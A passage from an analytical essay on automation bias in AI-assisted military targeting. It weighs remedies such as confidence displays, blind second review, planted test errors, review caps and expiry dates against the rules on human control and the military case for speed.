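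Experiencing an aid's failures in training seems to work better than hearing about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's mistakes in training checked more readings before accepting its later diagnoses, but the training did not eliminate insufficient checking. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, however, concluded that training can't prevent automation bias in either novices or experts.

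Training can also make officers trust a system too little. Many of the Australian trainee officers stopped trusting their labels after one mistake. To show an officer ten failures of a system that errs 2% of the time, an instructor would need about 500 realistic cases. Using only 40 cases with the same ten failures would save days, but trainees might conclude that the system is wrong a quarter of the time. It might help to tell them the true rate and spend the session on the conditions where errors are most common, such as old images and unfamiliar regions.

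### Answering for accuracy

Making people justify their decisions can reduce automation bias, depending on what they have to justify. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students in a flight simulator showed less of this bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for speed. A headquarters that holds staff accountable for the number of targets per day may therefore not get this benefit.

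Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that people think hardest when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone well informed whose opinion they don't know. When they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. A targeting officer usually knows what the commander wants, so questions from an inspector outside the command about a random sample of approvals and rejections would come closer to the conditions in which accountability helps.

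### Explanations, confidence scores and the approve button

Explaining the AI's recommendations is a popular remedy for passive approval, but it has a poor record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve the accuracy of the person and AI together. In a targeting cell, a paragraph explaining why a building is a rocket store could have the same effect. The Israeli experiments don't rule this out, because they measured approvals rather than accuracy.

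Confidence scores have done somewhat better. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some instructor pilots a continuously updated display of how confident an aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots stalled less often than those without the display and were more likely to reverse a wrong first response. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores could help people decide when to trust a model without making their decisions more accurate. They suggest that better decisions also require the person to know things the model doesn't. An analyst who sees a score of 55% has reason to be careful, but can't do much about the uncertainty with only the model's own data.

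A confidence score also has to match how often the software is right. About 90 of every 100 nominations marked 90% should be correct, and someone has to retest this whenever the software moves to a new region.

A display could instead show information that might contradict the recommendation, such as the date of the last image, any conflicting reports, and the databases that the software did not search. This is harder to fit on a small screen. In trials of Palantir's platform described by Janes, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Parts of the platform can be automated so that once a person approves a target, the software completes the link from sensor to weapon. A soldier who can see the target may know more than anyone at headquarters, in which case a small screen is not a great handicap, but someone using the same screen ten miles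 away has only a label and a button to go on.

### A judgment before the recommendation

Another approach requires reviewers to give their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of interrupting quick acceptance. People followed bad suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they still followed some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A military that chooses its software by asking users what they like may therefore choose a design that does less to prevent passive approval.

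This remedy is awkward to apply to targeting because the nomination is itself a hint. An analyst who receives a folder on one building out of 100,000 knows that the software flagged it as suspicious, even if the label is hidden. A headquarters could avoid this by mixing in buildings that the software did not nominate and asking the analyst to describe each one. If these made up a tenth of the folders, the analyst would have about 11% more work. The extra folders would also test for omission errors, since some of the buildings might be targets the software had missed.

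Even when committing first works as intended, it can lead people to keep a wrong first answer, as the West Point cadets sometimes did when the AI had the right one.

### A second reviewer with different data

The crew experiment found no benefit from adding a partner who watched the same instruments. A second reviewer needs different evidence from the first and should not know what the first decided. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed how strongly a previous verdict can sway experts. They gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said the prints came from a notorious misidentification. Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said they did not match, and one couldn't decide. The sample was very small, but the examiners were experienced.

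For the warehouse, this would mean giving the second reviewer the coordinates and a current image and asking what the place is, without showing the words "rocket store" until the reviewer has answered. The nearest existing procedure is the American one, in which outside agencies vet targets, but they start from the folder's description. Blind review of every target would need many more analysts, so a command would have to choose where to use it. Fixed targets in towns, with records nobody has updated for years, would be a sensible place to start.

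### Planted errors

Airport security services already test their staff with false cases. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and identifies it as a test afterwards. This measures how many threats the screener catches and makes threat images more common, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

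If a targeting cell adds 20 false nominations to a list of 1,000 and its reviewers reject 12 of them, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. After ten such lists, with 120 of 200 caught, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The commander can also use the rate to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed in the original list. If they correctly rejected 30 of the original nominations and catch 60% of errors, that list probably contained about 50 errors, of which 20 remain.

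The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If a cell plants buses labelled as missile carriers, it will learn only how well its staff catch that kind of error. To test for the kind of error that occurred at Minab, it would have to plant out-of-date records of places that had since changed use. A planted target could also end up in a real strike. Software would have to remove every false case before anyone assigned a weapon, and one failure could kill people. Planting errors is therefore safer in rehearsals and during the weeks spent preparing a deliberate target list than during fast operations.

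### Limits on volume and expiry dates

Cancer screening provides a model for limiting how many cases one person reviews. Under American rules, a technician who examines cervical smears by hand may look at no more than 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of just under five minutes a slide. The laboratory must also have at least a tenth of the apparently normal cases examined again. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked technicians were missing cancers.

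A similar cap for target reviewers would have to vary with the type of target, because five minutes is enough to review a tank in the desert but far too little to decide whether a man is a fighter. Commanders could evade a simple cap by counting a block of 40 buildings as one nomination, or by calling in untrained staff as extra reviewers. Even if commanders respected the cap, reviewers would still miss errors that their data can't reveal.

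Expiry dates would deal with one of those errors. At present, an old record can remain valid because nobody has reviewed it. With expiry dates, a fixed target would drop off the list, preventing a strike, if nobody had compared it with a recent image within, say, 90 days. Staff might respond by renewing hundreds of entries in an afternoon, so the software should accept a renewal only with a new image attached.

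### Records of review, and protection for people who object

To test any of these remedies, a headquarters would need to log at least which software contributed to each target, which sources the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed. Central Command told Airwars that it had no way of knowing whether AI had been involved in a fatal strike in Iraq, so some headquarters may not even record which software was used.

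The log should include rejection rates, but they make a bad target for staff. Reviewers who must reject 5% of nominations will reject 5%, whether or not those nominations are wrong. A sudden fall to zero is still worth investigating. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve the written reasoning that language models produce before they answer, for auditors to examine. They ask for that reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, but buyers have no dependable way to confirm this.

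People who object need protection as well as evidence. In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiments, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue. Only 4 of 40 real volunteers then gave the strongest shock, compared with 26 of 40 in the standard version. Seeing one person refuse may make it much easier for others to refuse, so a command that punishes its first objector probably deters several others from objecting.

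An option to hold a target is useful because wrongly holding a target does less harm than wrongly refusing it. In the earlier formula, if both mistakes are equally harmful and there is no personal penalty, an officer overrides the machine when the chance of error exceeds 0.5. If the building will still be there tomorrow and a day's delay does only a tenth as much harm as losing the target, the threshold for a hold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. But if the earlier personal penalty of 8 for wrongly stopping a target also applies to holds, the threshold is still 0.89, so the option changes little unless officers can use it without harming their careers.

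One way to lower the penalty comes from American aviation. Pilots can confidentially report their own unintentional violations to NASA, and the regulator generally waives the punishment if they report within ten days. An equivalent for targeting could protect officers who held off on a target that turned out to be valid. It is hard to say how much the aviation scheme has improved safety, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

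### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

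Some of these changes could supply independent evidence, because a recent photograph or a public map comes from outside the military's target database and can contradict it. The Decoder reports a similar suggestion from targeting experts, that software should compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send the discrepancies to a person. If Maven now does this for every fixed target, it reverses the practice Albergotti described, in which analysts requested a computer comparison only after noticing something odd themselves.

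Adding an AI checker may save lives only if it does more than reread the target record. Otherwise it gives analysts one more output to take on trust. Suppose a list has 1,000 fixed targets, 20 of them wrong, and analysts working without the checker catch 10. Suppose also that with the checker, they settle every flagged case correctly but only glance at the rest.

| | Checker uses independent sources | Checker rereads the same records |
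|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Correct targets flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong targets that get through | 4 | 16 |

The first checker cuts the number of wrong targets that get through from 10 to 4, and reviewing its 65 flags would take one analyst about 16 hours at 15 minutes each. The second raises the number to 16 because analysts treat unflagged targets as cleared. It would help slightly if they kept checking those targets as they did before. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI systems amplify existing failures and build them into the institution, which fairly describes the second column.

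Open sources also have faults. An enemy can add a false school to a public map, and a new clinic may not appear on any map for a year. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst who resolves a flag still has to get the record changed. Otherwise, the same thing may happen to the correction that happened to the 2019 note about Minab. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database.

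Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets. So a flag presumably can't stop a strike by itself, and its value depends on whether a commander may proceed without responding to it. Central Command could test the changes by running the new Maven on its prewar list of Iranian targets and counting how many known errors it flags, then publish the result.

### What the rules require

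Human approval, or something vaguer, is all that several of the rules and political statements demand.

| Rule or statement | Does it cover decision support? | What could an inspector measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, 1977 | Yes, through the duties of those who plan attacks | Whether staff did what was feasible in a given case |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, January 2023 edition | Apparently not, unless it is part of a weapon system | Testing and training for the weapon |
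| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | Whether training and testing took place |
| American and Chinese statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Only the final decision | Whether a human decides |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not by the usual definition | Nothing yet |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Perhaps | Whether a human is involved |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch, a maximum number of targets one person may review, or an age limit for the evidence. The rules for reviewing cervical smears are stricter in this respect.

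The Geneva protocol comes closest to requiring a real check, because those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. A 20-second approval would not meet this requirement if a further check was feasible, but what is feasible depends on the time and staff available, which commanders partly control. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires people to learn from the Minab strike and reform.

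Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in American weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, training and an interface that trained operators readily understand. The January 2023 edition replaced one from 2012, but Tan argued in July 2026 that the directive's definitions still needed updating.

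The directive seems to leave out a platform on which staff assemble a target list, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways complain, but the boundary is unclear. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems with software that identifies potential targets, cues them to an operator and prioritizes them. A lawyer could argue that Maven becomes part of such a system once a person's approval sends the fire order straight to a gun. Even then, the directive would require equipment tests and operator training but set no standard for how many bad recommendations operators must catch.

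The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general. It says states should train the people who use or approve it, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It isn't legally binding, and a state could meet the training provision with a one-hour class that doesn't change how people behave.

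JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and opponents included the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one.

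A ban on autonomous weapons could make passive approval more common. A state that wants to keep a fast system could add a person who presses a button and call the system decision support. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which might prevent this, but only if the experts define "meaningful" by what the person could find out and stop rather than by whether there is a button to press.

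In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their pledge does not cover the software used to warn of an attack. The first version of the 2023 declaration went further by calling for human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 omitted this.

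After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Requiring human involvement would not by itself ensure a real check, because a person who approves 1,000 targets without opening a folder is still involved in every decision.

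### Proposals for stricter rules

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. A named person would be accountable for every engagement that relied on AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force, and operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. They also propose legal reviews of the software, more testing under time pressure and better training. The proposal would close an obvious gap, but it needs a number or a test to define "carefully". Without a limit on volume, the named person could become the moral crumple zone that Elish described, held responsible for 1,000 decisions that nobody had time to check.

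*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Compliance with such a rule would be fairly easy to verify, because outsiders can see whether an audit has been published. But the rule would apply only after people had died, and a wartime pause could also lead to deaths unless it applied narrowly, for example to fixed targets with records of the same age. American policy has been moving in the opposite direction. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, blame the Pentagon's reversal of its civilian-harm procedures for additional civilian casualties and for leaving victims without access to amends.

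Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments to reserve for people. One possible division comes from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser answers whether it should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a community against the troops who depend on its help. Software might assist with the first question, but no fixed rule settles the second. Reserving the second question for a person would achieve little if that person had to answer it several hundred times a day.

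### The military case for speed

Officers have serious reasons to resist slower review. A mobile launcher may fire within minutes, and the people it kills count as much as those who die in a mistaken strike. An enemy with faster staff work could also hit first. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that American forces carried out ten times as many strikes on the first day in Iran as they could have before Maven. Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* reports that some critics of the Pentagon's 2022 civilian-harm plan thought additional review was slow and redundant, since planners already applied the laws of war, and said it hampered effectiveness on the battlefield.

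In the earlier example, the 20 reviewers approve 900 correct targets and 50 wrong ones when they receive 1,000 nominations a shift, and 4,500 correct and 450 wrong when they receive 5,000. Capping the list at 1,000 therefore prevents 400 mistaken strikes but misses 3,600 correct targets, or nine for each mistake prevented. An officer who thinks a mistaken strike is less than nine times as bad as a missed target should oppose the cap. That view is defensible when the targets are launchers about to fire on a city, but much harder to defend when they are half-empty storage buildings, particularly if the mistakes include schools.

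Summers accepts that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and concludes that they should redesign it. Several of the remedies would take little or no time from an urgent decision. Software can log reviews automatically and display the date of the last image beside the approve button, and staff can check fixed targets against new images in the weeks before a war. Staff could still send a newly spotted launcher to a commander within minutes, with fewer checks and a higher accepted risk of error, but a building that has stood for ten years would need a new image first.
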